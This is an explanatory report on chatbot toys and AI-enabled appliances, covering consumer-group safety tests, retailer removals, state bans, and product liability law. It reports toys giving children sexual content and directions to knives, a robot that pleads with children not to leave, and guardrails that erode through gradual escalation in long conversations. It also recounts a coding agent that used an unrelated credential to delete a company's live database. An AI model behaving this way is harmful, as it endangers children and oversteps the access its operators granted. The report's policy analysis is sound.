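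## Chatbots in children's toys

A talking toy usually can't control appliances or door locks, so its language model can do harm mainly through conversation. Toys are the best-documented products with added language models. Since late 2025, consumer groups have repeatedly tested chatbot toys, large retailers have withdrawn many of them, and California and New York have passed laws that will temporarily ban their sale.

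### How a toy holds a conversation

Talking toys are older than language models. A child talked to Mattel's Hello Barbie, released in 2015, by holding down the doll's belt buckle to record a question. The doll sent the recording over the internet to a server, where software picked the most suitable reply from thousands of lines that writers had prepared. Hello Barbie could say only those lines, but it could bring up a detail from a conversation weeks later, according to *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, the consumer group PIRG's annual toy report (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025).

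Newer toys replace the prepared lines with a rented language model. In a typical design, when a child asks a toy bear where rain comes from, the bear records the question and sends it over the home's Wi-Fi to the toy maker's servers. Software there turns the speech into text and adds the conversation so far and some instructions, perhaps to act as a cheerful bear, use short words and avoid violence. It sends all this to a model provider, which returns a written answer. The software may check the answer with a filter before another program reads it aloud in the bear's voice.

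The instructions and the filter are guardrails, meant to keep a model's output within set limits. Hello Barbie hardly needed them, because its writers had approved every line.

Toys can also mishear people. Miko 3, a small robot with a screen and wheels, sometimes misheard "Hey Miko" as "CS GO", the name of a shooting game for players aged 17 and over, and then chatted about the game even when the user's age was set to five. The toys that Murray and colleagues tested differed in when they listened. One recorded only while someone held a button. Another started recording at a wake word and continued until ten seconds after the person stopped talking. A third listened all the time, which the researchers discovered when it joined a nearby conversation.

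A toy maker can easily rent a model. According to da Costa in *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, PIRG's researchers built chatbots for an imaginary teddy bear in 15 minutes, and the main providers asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. OpenAI doesn't let children under 13 use ChatGPT, but it lets other companies build children's products on its models, provided they keep minors safe.

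### The 2025 tests

For the 2025 report, PIRG bought four toys. One, a plastic robot advertised as using ChatGPT, couldn't stay connected long enough to test. The researchers asked the other three where to find knives, guns, matches, pills and plastic bags, and asked about sex, drugs and violence. They did this in short exchanges and in conversations of ten minutes to an hour, and set the user's age to five on the two toys that allowed it.

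In short exchanges, all three toys mostly avoided questions about sex, drugs and violence or referred the child to an adult. Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket unrelated to the chatbot of the same name, also refused most questions about dangerous objects. Miko 3 did too, although it suggested where to find matches and plastic bags.

Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy, did much worse. It named places to look for knives, pills and matches, often while advising the child to ask an adult. In long conversations it became sexually explicit. When a researcher raised a single sexual topic, the bear described it in detail and introduced others. Murray and colleagues accept that a child is unlikely to ask the same questions, but a child wouldn't have to think of the topics the bear introduced.

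The researchers also tested what happened when someone wanted to stop playing. When one told Miko 3 "I need to leave you now", it answered that it really enjoyed being with them. The toy also rewarded daily use with virtual gems and sometimes suggested content that required a $14.99 monthly subscription. The maker has a financial reason to design a toy this way because a child who keeps playing is more likely to ask a parent to subscribe.

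### Why long conversations go wrong

Kumma's guardrails worked better at the start of a conversation than later. OpenAI had acknowledged the same problem in ChatGPT in August 2025, when it wrote that parts of a model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation gets longer.

One likely reason is that the model processes the whole conversation again before each reply, so the maker's instructions become a smaller part of the text. Instructions of 200 words make up half the text after 200 words of talk, but only about 3% after an hour of talk at 100 words a minute. Earlier replies also serve as examples for later ones. Once the bear has answered a slightly unsuitable question, a worse one is only a small step further, and a filter that checks each reply separately may miss the drift. Microsoft researchers showed in 2024 that gradual escalation could get past the safeguards of several leading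 chatbots.

Miko 3 avoided this problem in 2025 largely because, in its normal mode, it seemed to keep nothing from one question to the next, so nobody could lead it gradually toward a forbidden topic. When a researcher told it his favorite color and then asked what it was, the toy gave no answer. This lack of memory makes a toy safer but duller. Curio's Grok remembered the conversation and still kept to its limits, so a toy can have both memory and safety, although its maker probably has to do more testing.

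### The 2026 tests

In November 2026 PIRG published tests of seven toys, including some it had tested before. The table shows results for four companies' toys in both years, as reported in Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) and Giella's *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (2026).

| Toy | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FoloToy Kumma | Sexually explicit in long conversations | Cut off unsuitable topics, even in longer conversations |
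| Miko 3 | Sometimes protested when the user left | Protested less, and owners could switch the chatbot off |
| Curio Grok | Mostly kept to its limits | Listened to nearby conversations whenever it was on |
| Alilo Smart AI Bunny | Sexually explicit | Sexually explicit again, and gave places to find knives and bleach |

The other toy that gave sexually explicit answers in 2026 was GoLabs' AI Panda, a $120 stuffed animal. It also gave testers a ten-point list of places to find knives and explained how to light a match. With both the panda and the bunny, the guardrails became less reliable as conversations went on. A third company's robotic pet, the Ropet, took photographs of a researcher while in a mode that supposedly prevented this.

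Kumma's improvement suggests that a small company can fix the worst failures with rented models. Alilo also had a warning from the same testers and a year to fix its bunny. It told NBC News in December 2025 that it was conducting a "rigorous and detailed review".

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews children's media, separately tested Miko 3, Curio's Grem and a plush toy called Bondu for its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026). Testers set up accounts for children aged six to 13, asked prepared questions and played freely with the toys. They judged 27% of the toys' outputs unsuitable for children, including risky advice and content about drugs and self-harm. The group recommended against AI toys for children aged five and under and urged caution for those aged six to 12.

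### What the percentages can't show

The 27% is the share of unsuitable outputs in a test that included questions about sensitive subjects, so it can't be the share a child would hear in ordinary play. In a poll, only 4% of parents whose children used AI toys reported an inappropriate remark. Common Sense Media compares the two figures and concludes that the true rate is much higher than 4%, but a share of outputs isn't directly comparable to a share of parents. The poll is also weak evidence of safety, since another 33% of those parents weren't sure.

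Even a very low rate of unsuitable replies could affect most families. If one reply in 5,000 were unsuitable in ordinary play, a child who heard 50 replies a day would hear three or four unsuitable ones a year, probably with no parent in the room. Nobody has published the real rate, although toy makers that store transcripts could estimate it.

PIRG's sample is a limited guide to the market. Two of the seven toys it tested in 2026 gave sexually explicit answers. Even if PIRG had drawn the seven at random from those on sale, the share of all AI toys that give such answers could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 71%. PIRG chose the toys itself, so even that range is unreliable.

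These tests are much better at disproving a claim of safety, because one bad conversation is enough. Contixo advertised its AI Pixie-Paw, a plush cat, as offering "safe roleplay" to children as young as three. *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that NBC News found in November 2026 that the cat would describe massacres and sexual violence in graphic detail. Contixo's claim of safety was AI-washing, even though the cat did contain a real chatbot.

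### Suspensions, a leak and empty shelves

Providers and retailers acted before most governments did. Within about a week of PIRG's 2025 report, OpenAI had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, according to OPB's *Consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025). FoloToy stopped selling its AI toys for a time, then put its Kumma bear back on sale. The suspension shows that a model provider can act quickly against a careless customer, but OpenAI's monitoring had not stopped the bear before outsiders bought and tested one.

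Privacy failures can be harder to detect by talking to a toy. In January 2026 the security researchers Joseph Thacker and Joel Margolis found that anyone with a Google account could log in to a Bondu website and read children's conversations with the company's toy. The site exposed more than 50,000 transcripts and details such as children's names and birth dates. Bondu closed the site within minutes of hearing from the researchers and said it had found no sign that anyone else had accessed the data.

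This was an ordinary security mistake rather than a prompt injection, but Bondu had conversations to leak only because the toy contains a chatbot. Bondu provides the transcripts so that parents can check what their children are hearing. A company that stores nothing avoids this risk but leaves parents less able to supervise the toy.

In mid-November 2026, after NBC's reporters contacted them, Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to remove the Contixo cat. Belsky (2026) reports in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's also removed products that PIRG had flagged. On November 23, more than 150 organizations and experts, including the children's group Fairplay, asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling all AI toys for children.

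By December 2, Amazon had removed most of them, according to Fairplay. Amazon now requires brands to get approval before selling AI toys. *Amazon removes AI toys from unapproved brands after safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) lists the conditions: the toy must suit children, the brand must follow privacy law and obtain parental consent where required, and parents must be able to control the child's activity and data. The conditions don't require toys to pass a conversation test, and Amazon hasn't explained how it will judge whether a toy suits children. As of early December, eBay had not taken similar steps.

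The removals included toys from Miko and Curio, which had done comparatively well in PIRG's tests. Miko replied that PIRG's 2026 report had named its guardrails the most consistent, and that its robot beats leading general-purpose models in the company's own safety tests. PIRG's finding deserves more weight than the company's tests because PIRG had no reason to favor Miko.

A retailer's ban also depends on how sellers describe their products. The coalition found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site. Many were promoted for children as young as three, although the age setting on their listings was 16 to 18. AI companions for adults stayed on sale. Fairplay said the ban had already missed a few children's toys.

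### Do children gain anything?

In their PIRG report, Murray and colleagues accept that chatbots could give children personal help with learning and supplement the work of teachers and parents. Any such benefit matters, because even a small risk would be too much if AI toys gave children nothing. They cite a study in which talking with a chatbot improved results in elementary school classes in English as a foreign language, and early research on university courses that adapt lessons to each student. They add that researchers want systems designed for particular lessons, whereas the toys use general-purpose models.

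There is good evidence that young children can learn from a talking machine. In 2022 Ying Xu and colleagues reported an experiment with 117 children aged three to six, who listened to a story read by either a person or a smart speaker. Some also answered questions about the story as they listened. Those children understood it better, and the speaker's questions helped about as much as the person's.

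But the researchers had prepared the speaker's questions in advance, so by the with-and-without test, a talking toy might keep much of its benefit if a good script replaced the language model. A model lets the toy discuss any subject a child raises, which is valuable if the child asks about volcanoes and the scriptwriters covered only dinosaurs. It also gives wrong answers. Common Sense Media found confidently stated errors about science and history, which children are poorly equipped to notice. Some of the toys that NBC tested had trouble spelling "apple".

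The comparison with ordinary toys is less favorable. In 2016 Anna Sosa, a speech researcher in Arizona, recorded 26 parents playing with babies aged 10 to 16 months. Parents spoke about 40 words a minute with electronic toys, 56 with traditional toys and 67 with books. The electronic toys had no AI, and the babies were younger than most children who own AI toys, so the result may not apply to chatbots. A chatbot that asks questions could get a four-year-old to talk more, though it could also give a tired parent a reason to talk less.

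Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) cites the rule of thumb that a good toy is "90% kid and 10% toy". A chatbot that supplies the story and the jokes leaves less for the child to invent. This worry is sensible, but many children also enjoy being told a story, and that enjoyment is a benefit. Common Sense Media found that AI toys could hold a curious child's attention, make up stories using the child's name and interests, and handle simple requests such as telling a joke. It found no evidence that they teach better than traditional toys or time with a parent.

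Makers of AI toys emphasize companionship more than parents do. In Common Sense Media's poll, 70% of parents rated help with learning as extremely or very important. Only 22% wanted an AI toy to be a companion, and 56% specifically did not. Miko's packaging calls the robot a "best buddy". A toy designed to teach could drop most of the features that worry researchers, including displays of sadness when a child leaves.

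Miko 3 would be well suited to an experiment, because many of its games don't use the chatbot and owners can now turn the chatbot off. Researchers could give the robot to 200 families, switch the chatbot on for a randomly chosen half, and compare the children's vocabulary and play after six months. No such study appears to exist. A chatbot designed for a particular kind of learning probably helps some children, but nobody has yet shown that the companion toys on sale help more than scripted versions would.

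### California's ban

On September 10, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 867, which bans the manufacture and sale of toys with companion chatbots for children under 16. The ban starts on January 1, 2027 and ends on January 1, 2031.

The term "companion chatbot" comes from SB 243, a California law of 2025 on chatbot safety. That law defines it as an AI system that converses in natural language, gives adaptive, humanlike responses, and can meet a user's social needs, for example by keeping up a relationship over many conversations. The definition leaves out three kinds of product:

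- Chatbots used only for work such as customer service, research or technical help.
- Video game characters that can discuss only the game and can't talk about mental health, self-harm or sex.
- Smart speakers that act as voice assistants, as long as they don't keep up a relationship or produce responses likely to stir the user's emotions.

Hello Barbie's scripted replies would be hard to describe as adaptive, so a maker could probably still sell a talking doll like it. A toy that answers questions with a language model but forgets each one, as Miko 3 mostly did in 2025, is a harder case. Its maker could argue that the toy can't sustain a relationship, but would have to explain why the robot called itself the child's friend.

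The main objection to SB 867 is that it bans safe and unsafe toys alike. Kumma's maker repaired the bear's guardrails within a year, but from January it will be unable to sell the bear to Californian children, just as Alilo will be unable to sell them its bunny. The ban therefore gives companies less reason to develop safe toys. It would also stop companies from selling an effective language tutor if the tutor was friendly enough to count as a companion.

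Senator Steve Padilla, who introduced the bill, describes it as a way to "hit the pause button" while the state works out proper protections. Supporters of such bans think makers should have to prove their toys are safe before selling them. J. Paul Wright of Alliance 4 Children, a British group that signed the letter to Amazon, wants AI toys kept out of toy boxes until an independent party has shown they are safe. R.J. Cross of PIRG argues that the long-term effects of AI companions on young children won't be known until the first generation raised with them grows up.

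The case for a pause is stronger than it would be for most products, because no agreed test distinguishes safe toys from unsafe ones. American law limits lead in a child's toy to 100 parts per million, which a laboratory can measure, but sets no similar limit for conversation. Showing with 95% confidence that a toy goes badly wrong in fewer than one conversation in 10,000 would take about 30,000 test conversations without a failure. Software could simulate a child in that many conversations, but someone would first have to decide what counts as a failure for a four-year-old and for a 12-year-old.

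A better test wouldn't resolve Cross's worry about development, and four years without sales won't either unless somebody uses the time for research. The law will expire in 2031 whether or not California has written the protections Padilla wants. Researchers can't follow a three-year-old to adulthood in four years, so legislators will have to judge the effects on childhood from much shorter studies.

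The age limit is harder to justify for older teenagers than for young children. A 15-year-old in California may use ChatGPT on a phone, since OpenAI's minimum age is 13, but a shop may not sell the same teenager a robot that contains a companion version of ChatGPT. However, a limit of 12 would encourage makers to avoid the restriction by labeling young children's toys for ages 13 and over. Common Sense Media found toys with that label that were cuddly and colorful and appeared in advertisements with children aged three to eight.

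### New York and other governments

On November 24, 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a five-year ban on making, distributing and selling chatbot toys for children aged 12 and under. The ban starts on February 22, 2027, and violations can cost up to $15,000 a day each, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Five Years* (2026). The governor's office describes the banned toys as ones that "use the internet" to converse with children. If the courts read the law that narrowly, a maker might avoid it by running a small model inside the toy. That would reduce the privacy risk, but a small model's guardrails may well be worse.

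Neither law was in force for the 2026 holiday season. Amazon has said it won't sell the toys in California once the ban begins, according to KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns*. A bill in the Pennsylvania House would impose a three-year pause.

The GUARD Act, a federal bill that senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal announced in October 2025, would ban companion chatbots for minors, whether or not they are in a toy. It does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. In September 2025, the FTC ordered OpenAI and six other companies to report how their chatbots may affect children and teenagers.

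The European Union's new toy safety rules instead require makers of connected toys to assess risks to children's mental health, which lets careful makers keep selling them. But makers assess their own toys, which may not protect children enough, since Alilo had also promised a careful review.

A sales ban is the only remedy so far that covers useless toys as well as dangerous ones, because it doesn't depend on a false advertisement or a proven injury. But it also bans useful toys. That is easier to accept for a stuffed animal that a three-year-old can do without than for a product such as a refrigerator, where some buyers may rely on voice control. A sales ban also doesn't affect toys that families already own. The coalition asked Amazon and eBay to warn families who had bought one and offer them a refund.

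## Who is responsible when the added model causes harm

A sales ban does not help someone a product has already harmed. That person needs a company to claim against, but when a product uses a language model rented from another company, more companies are involved and each can blame the others. Adding a model could therefore weaken accountability.

### A heater that nobody meant to switch on

Suppose a woman going out for the evening tells her electric heater, "It's warm enough in the bedroom." Its language model treats this as a request to keep the bedroom warm and turns the heater on. A blanket lying against the heater catches fire, and the fire does €4,000 of damage. The table shows each party's responsibility for the damage. In the table, "cloud platform" means the company whose computers run the heater maker's software.

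| Party | What it can see | What it can change | What the woman could claim from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The text sent to the model and the answer, if it keeps them | The model, and when to retire it | Damages for a defective component |
| Cloud platform | Traffic and outages | Its servers | Usually nothing, unless its own service failed |
| Heater maker | The request, the command and the heater's state, if it keeps them | The model's instructions, the limits on heating, the choice of provider | Damages for a defective product or careless design |
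| Retailer | Complaints and returns | What it stocks | A refund for faulty goods, and sometimes damages |
| User | What she said and what happened | Her wording, the heater's position, whether she installs updates | Nothing, and her own carelessness could reduce her compensation |

The maker had the best chance of preventing the fire, because it could have required confirmation before the heater came on in an empty house. It is also the only company that could match the woman's words to what the heater did.

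*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an accident in April at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. A coding agent from Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had a problem with a password-like credential. It found another credential in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at PocketOS's cloud provider, including the company's live database. PocketOS, Cursor, Anthropic and the cloud provider all had some part in the accident. Brinsa argues that responsibility should rest with whoever wrote the instructions, granted the authority and controlled the evidence.

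### How a model could dilute responsibility

Contracts can move the cost of an accident away from the company that caused it. In their standard terms, model providers commonly cap their liability to a business customer at about a year's fees. Under such a cap, a heater maker that pays a provider $8 a year for each of 100,000 heaters could recover at most $800,000, even if the model caused fires in dozens of homes. Some companies pass losses on to their customers. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves clients to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

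The model may also have changed by the time anyone investigates. Providers often retire a model within a year or two of releasing it, while a heater can last ten. If the provider replaced the model after the fire, an expert who tests the heater will be testing a different model from the one that was running during the fire.

Even the same model may not repeat its mistake. If it misreads the woman's sentence once in 200 attempts, an expert who replays the sentence 50 times has a 78% chance of seeing no error. With 1,000 replays, the chance of seeing at least one is over 99%. Enough replays can therefore make the randomness manageable, but only if the expert still has the old model, the maker's instructions and the list of devices the model received.

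Missing records are the most serious difficulty. If nobody saved the woman's request or the model's command, the maker can suggest that she turned on the heater herself and forgot.

### Air Canada's chatbot

Blaming the software has not worked well for companies so far. The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that someone who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But it linked to a page that said the airline would not reduce a fare after the trip.

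Moffatt booked flights to Toronto and back for C$1,630.36, applied for a refund within the 90 days, and received nothing. An Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The airline still argued before the tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He ruled that the chatbot was part of the website, that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers did not have to check one page against another.

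Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and the fare the chatbot had led Moffatt to expect. With interest and fees, the total came to C$812.02.

The case is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. Business Law Today points out that a tribunal decided it rather than a court, so no court has to follow it. The chatbot also may not have contained a language model. Moffatt used it about three weeks before the release of ChatGPT, and the law firm McMillan writes in *A Word of Caution* that the decision leaves it unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how it worked.

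Moffatt also had unusually good evidence, a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, which someone speaking to a heater would not have. The screenshot was enough for Moffatt to win against an airline without a lawyer, and the tribunal did not have to determine why the chatbot had got the rule wrong.

### Later rulings and the FTC

In 2024, a court in Kiel, Germany, held a business-information website responsible for a false report that its software had automatically published about a company. In the United States that year, a federal judge let job applicants pursue discrimination claims against Workday, which supplied screening software to employers, on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. The ruling only allowed the case to continue, but it suggests that a supplier can be sued along with the employers that use its software.

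The FTC has taken a similar position on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said at a Reuters event on September 25, 2026 that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" According to Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, Ferguson also criticized companies for trying to escape liability by describing agents as if they were people. PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) reports that businesses using agents cannot abdicate responsibility when something goes wrong.

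State attorneys general are applying privacy and discrimination laws to AI, just as they are applying consumer law, according to PYMNTS's *State AGs Put Businesses on Notice* (2026).

Ferguson does not want new laws yet, but he said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan concludes that companies will in effect need tamper-proof logs of who authorized a task, what permissions the agent had and which limits applied. That is a reasonable forecast of what FTC investigators will ask for, but a speech doesn't require a heater maker to keep any records, and the FTC would not sue on behalf of one woman whose bedroom burned.

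Laws that depend on intent fit AI agents less well than product liability law, which doesn't require it. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee in the autumn that American hacking law requires a person to "intentionally access" a computer, which is hard to show when an agent broke in without anyone asking it to.

### What the new European law changes

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. Member states must apply it in national law to products that go on the market on or after December 9, 2026. Liability is strict, so an injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred, and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public can expect or that the law requires.

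In the European Union, software now counts as a product, even if it runs on a distant server. A digital service counts as a component if the product can't perform one of its functions without it. The EU's examples are a service that regulates a smart fridge's temperature and a voice assistant that controls products. So if a heater relies on a rented language model and a defect in the model harms someone, that person can claim from the heater's maker, the model's provider, or both. Either company may have to pay the full amount and then recover a share from the other. If the maker is outside the EU, the person can also claim from the importer.

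The directive deals directly with several of the ways a model could dilute responsibility:

- A company that puts its own name on a product counts as its manufacturer, even if others made all of it.
- No contract can limit what a company owes the injured person. Companies can still settle among themselves who finally pays.
- The maker stays liable for defects that arise after the sale from software, updates or connected services under its control, and from a failure to supply needed safety updates. It can't escape by showing that the heater was safe when it left the shop.
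- An outsider's attack doesn't reduce the maker's liability if the product was less secure than the public can expect. This could cover a prompt injection that turns on a heater.
- A warning that the AI can make mistakes doesn't make a defective product safe.

An update that adds a language model to an older appliance might bring it under the new rules. The directive treats a product as new after a "substantial modification." A software update can count as one if it increases the danger and changes the product's purpose or performance in a way the maker's original risk assessment did not foresee. An update that lets users control a heater through open-ended conversation might qualify, but one that makes a kitchen camera better at recognizing food probably wouldn't.

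Makers have a defense if they prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A heater maker might argue that no test could have predicted this particular misreading. I doubt this argument would succeed, because engineers know that language models misread requests, and the directive's preamble keeps makers liable for products designed with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour". No court has ruled on it yet.

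### Proof under the directive

The woman would first present enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as the fire service's report and her own account. The court could then order the maker to disclose relevant evidence and, if necessary, put it in a form she can understand. If the maker refused, the court would presume the heater was defective.

The court would also presume a defect if the heater broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. A heater that turns on without a command sounds like an obvious malfunction, but the maker may dispute that this happened. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of the fire. She doesn't have to explain how the model works. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

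These rules have a gap because a company has to disclose only evidence that it has, and a maker that never recorded the request has no record of it to disclose. The court may presume a defect when a product lacks logging that the law requires, but the main European duty to log applies to "high-risk" AI, such as systems that screen job applicants, and an ordinary electric heater is unlikely to qualify. The high-risk duties have also been postponed to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. Keeping no logs is still risky for the maker, because it would have nothing to rebut the woman's account with.

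The directive covers injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover the heater itself, wasted electricity, a leak of conversations, or groceries that a refrigerator ordered by mistake. It also wouldn't cover Moffatt's claim, which was for a purely financial loss. People with such losses have to rely on contract, privacy or negligence law.

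A separate directive would have made claims based on carelessness easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian member of the European Parliament Brando Benifei discusses the gaps this left and argues for trying again. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the centrist parties disagree. A Green member complained that "if a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative," though product liability already covers exploding chargers.

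### Which countries are ready

Many governments will probably miss the deadline. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had draft laws, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

Germany's parliament scheduled a final vote on its new product liability law for October 8, according to Hausding (2026) in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*. The governing coalition announced that week that the law had passed, in a press release titled *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects the rules to apply there from December 9. As of December 4, Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament, according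 to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Slovakia and the Netherlands were close to finishing in the summer and may have done so since.

A directive generally binds governments rather than companies. Until Austria passes its new law, Austrian courts will apply the old one, interpreting it in line with the directive where the old law's wording allows. If two neighbors buy the same heater next week, one in Austria and the other in Germany, they could have different rights.

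The rules should be nearly identical once every country adopts them, because the directive forbids stricter or looser versions on most points. But Reed Smith notes that Finland doesn't allow the defense that a defect was undiscoverable, and that Finland and Sweden have drafted rules that seem to set a lower threshold for easing the burden of proof, which may conflict with the directive.

### The American rules

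Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, and every state treats a heater as a product. If one starts a fire, the maker can't avoid a claim by blaming the heater's software. In 2013, an Oklahoma jury awarded $3 million against Toyota over a car that had accelerated and crashed, after the plaintiffs' experts had spent months studying the car's source code. Retailers are more exposed to claims than in Europe because many states let an injured buyer sue any seller in the supply chain, though others protect sellers who did nothing wrong.

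The model provider's liability is less certain. American courts have often treated software supplied on its own as a service or as information, neither of which is subject to strict liability. That may be changing. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against Character.AI over her son's death, but only where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties later agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would classify AI systems as products nationwide, but it does not appear to have become law.

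American plaintiffs have one advantage over most Europeans: they can already demand a company's internal documents before trial. But they also need money to make use of those documents. Hiring experts to study software for months makes sense in a case worth millions, but it would cost far more than the woman could win for a €4,000 fire.

### Logs and notice of changes

The argument that a language model dilutes accountability is therefore mostly wrong about the law. The company that deals with the customer usually remains responsible, and in Europe adding a model gives the customer another party to sue. Microsoft's argument that its Australian subsidiary was only a reseller shows that companies still dispute which of them should pay, as they have long done. The evidence supports the narrower complaint that proving the facts can be too expensive even when the responsible company is easy to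 identify.

Insurers reduce this problem. The woman's home insurer would probably pay for the damage to the bedroom and could then claim the money back from the maker, as the directive allows. An insurer with 50 similar fires can afford an expert and may notice that they all involved the same heater. People without insurance, or with an unusual accident, don't get that help.

A duty to keep logs would help most. For each command that turns on heat, opens a lock or starts a motor, a useful log would record the request as the software understood it, the version of the model, the command it wrote, and the device's response. At 5 kilobytes per command, a household's 7,300 commands a year would take up less than 40 megabytes. The drawback is privacy, since the log would also record what people say at home, and the Bondu toy showed how easily such records can leak. The maker could reduce the risk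 by storing the log on the device, leaving out commands for lamps and music, and letting only the owner release it. In Europe, people can bring claims up to three years after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, so a log that deletes itself after a month would often be gone by then. The device should at least save the relevant entries whenever something overheats.

Notice of model changes would cost less but be less effective. Few owners would read a message that their heater had a new model. Notice would be more useful to the maker, which could rerun its safety tests before the change reached anyone's home. Those tests need to check individual commands as well as average accuracy, as Amazon's tests of pruned models showed. Providers should also keep retired models available for investigations. Storing a model is cheap, and an expert could then run the woman's sentence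 through it 1,000 times.

### Would liability deter useless features?

A maker that has to pay for accidents has a reason to leave out a dangerous feature, and that reason is stronger the more often victims can prove their case. The previous estimate for a home with a low error rate was about 0.04 dangerous actions a year. If one in 1,000 of these causes $20,000 of damage, the expected damage is $8 per home over ten years. If only one victim in four can prove the claim, the maker expects to pay $2 per home.

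Suppose a useless model earns the maker $5 per heater, because "AI" on the box attracts some buyers, while a useful one earns $30. If the maker expects to pay $2 per heater in liability, it includes either model. If easier proof raises that to $8, it includes only the useful one, even though who is responsible does not change.

This result assumes that people use both features equally, which is unlikely. If owners give the useless model one command for every 20 they give the useful one, its expected damage falls to 40 cents, and the maker keeps the useless model. Liability makes a maker pay for harm, and a feature that nobody uses does little harm unless it acts without being asked. A maker could owe more for a very useful feature because people rely on it. That is acceptable if the benefit exceeds the damage, but it makes liability a poor way to identify useless features.

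Investors can further weaken the effect of liability by bidding up the share price. In the earlier refrigerator example, an expected liability of $10 per refrigerator would cancel shareholders' gain from a 0.1% rise in the share price, but canceling their gain from a 0.2% rise would take $110.

American law could in principle treat useless features more harshly than European law does. Courts in many states weigh a design's risks against its usefulness and ask whether a safer alternative was available. If a language model adds nothing, the alternative is the same product without it, and the maker would struggle to explain what buyers would lose. No American court appears to have decided a case on this argument, and it would help only after an accident that the model caused. Under the European directive, defectiveness depends on safety and expressly not on fitness for use, so a pointless feature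 is no more defective than a valuable one that is equally dangerous.

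## Labels and security standards

Liability takes effect only after an accident, whereas a label could help buyers while they are still choosing. A presence label would show that a product contains AI, a security label would show that it meets a security standard, and a functional label would show what the language model does for the user. Only the functional label directly addresses the problem of language models that add nothing to a product, and no government appears to require one for appliances.

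A label that simply discloses the presence of a language model would be the same on a refrigerator whose model halves a family's food waste as on one whose model only provides weather forecasts. Many makers already print "AI" on the box to attract attention, so a law requiring the word would mostly give them free, official-looking advertising. Where the word deters shoppers, as it did in the Washington State experiments, it would do so whether or not the model was useful.

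### How silence can become informative

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that sellers will reveal their products' quality even if no law requires it, as long as buyers can check what they reveal. Suppose five refrigerators look the same, but their language models are worth $0, $50, $100, $150 and $200 to a typical buyer. Buyers know these values but can't tell which refrigerator is which, so they will pay the average, $100, for any of the language models.

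The maker of the $200 model can get a higher price by publishing a test result. Buyers then know that the models without published results no longer include the best one, so they offer less for them.

| Makers who publish a result | What buyers pay for a silent maker's model |
|---|---|
| None | $100 |
| $200 | $75 |
| $200 and $150 | $50 |
| $200, $150 and $100 | $25 |
| All except $0 | $0 |

At each step, the maker with the best unpublished result earns more by publishing it. Eventually, only the useless model has no published result, so buyers can infer that it is worth nothing.

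The process stops early if testing is expensive. If testing costs $30 per refrigerator, the maker of the $50 model would keep only $20 after publishing, but it earns $25 by staying silent. It therefore stays silent, and buyers can't distinguish its refrigerator from the one with the useless model.

Vague claims stop the process altogether. All five makers can truthfully print "smarter food care with AI", which advertising law allows, so buyers learn nothing from the slogan and go back to paying $100. If makers print a dollar figure that nobody checks, the maker of the useless model can also print $200, although advertising law forbids inventing the figure.

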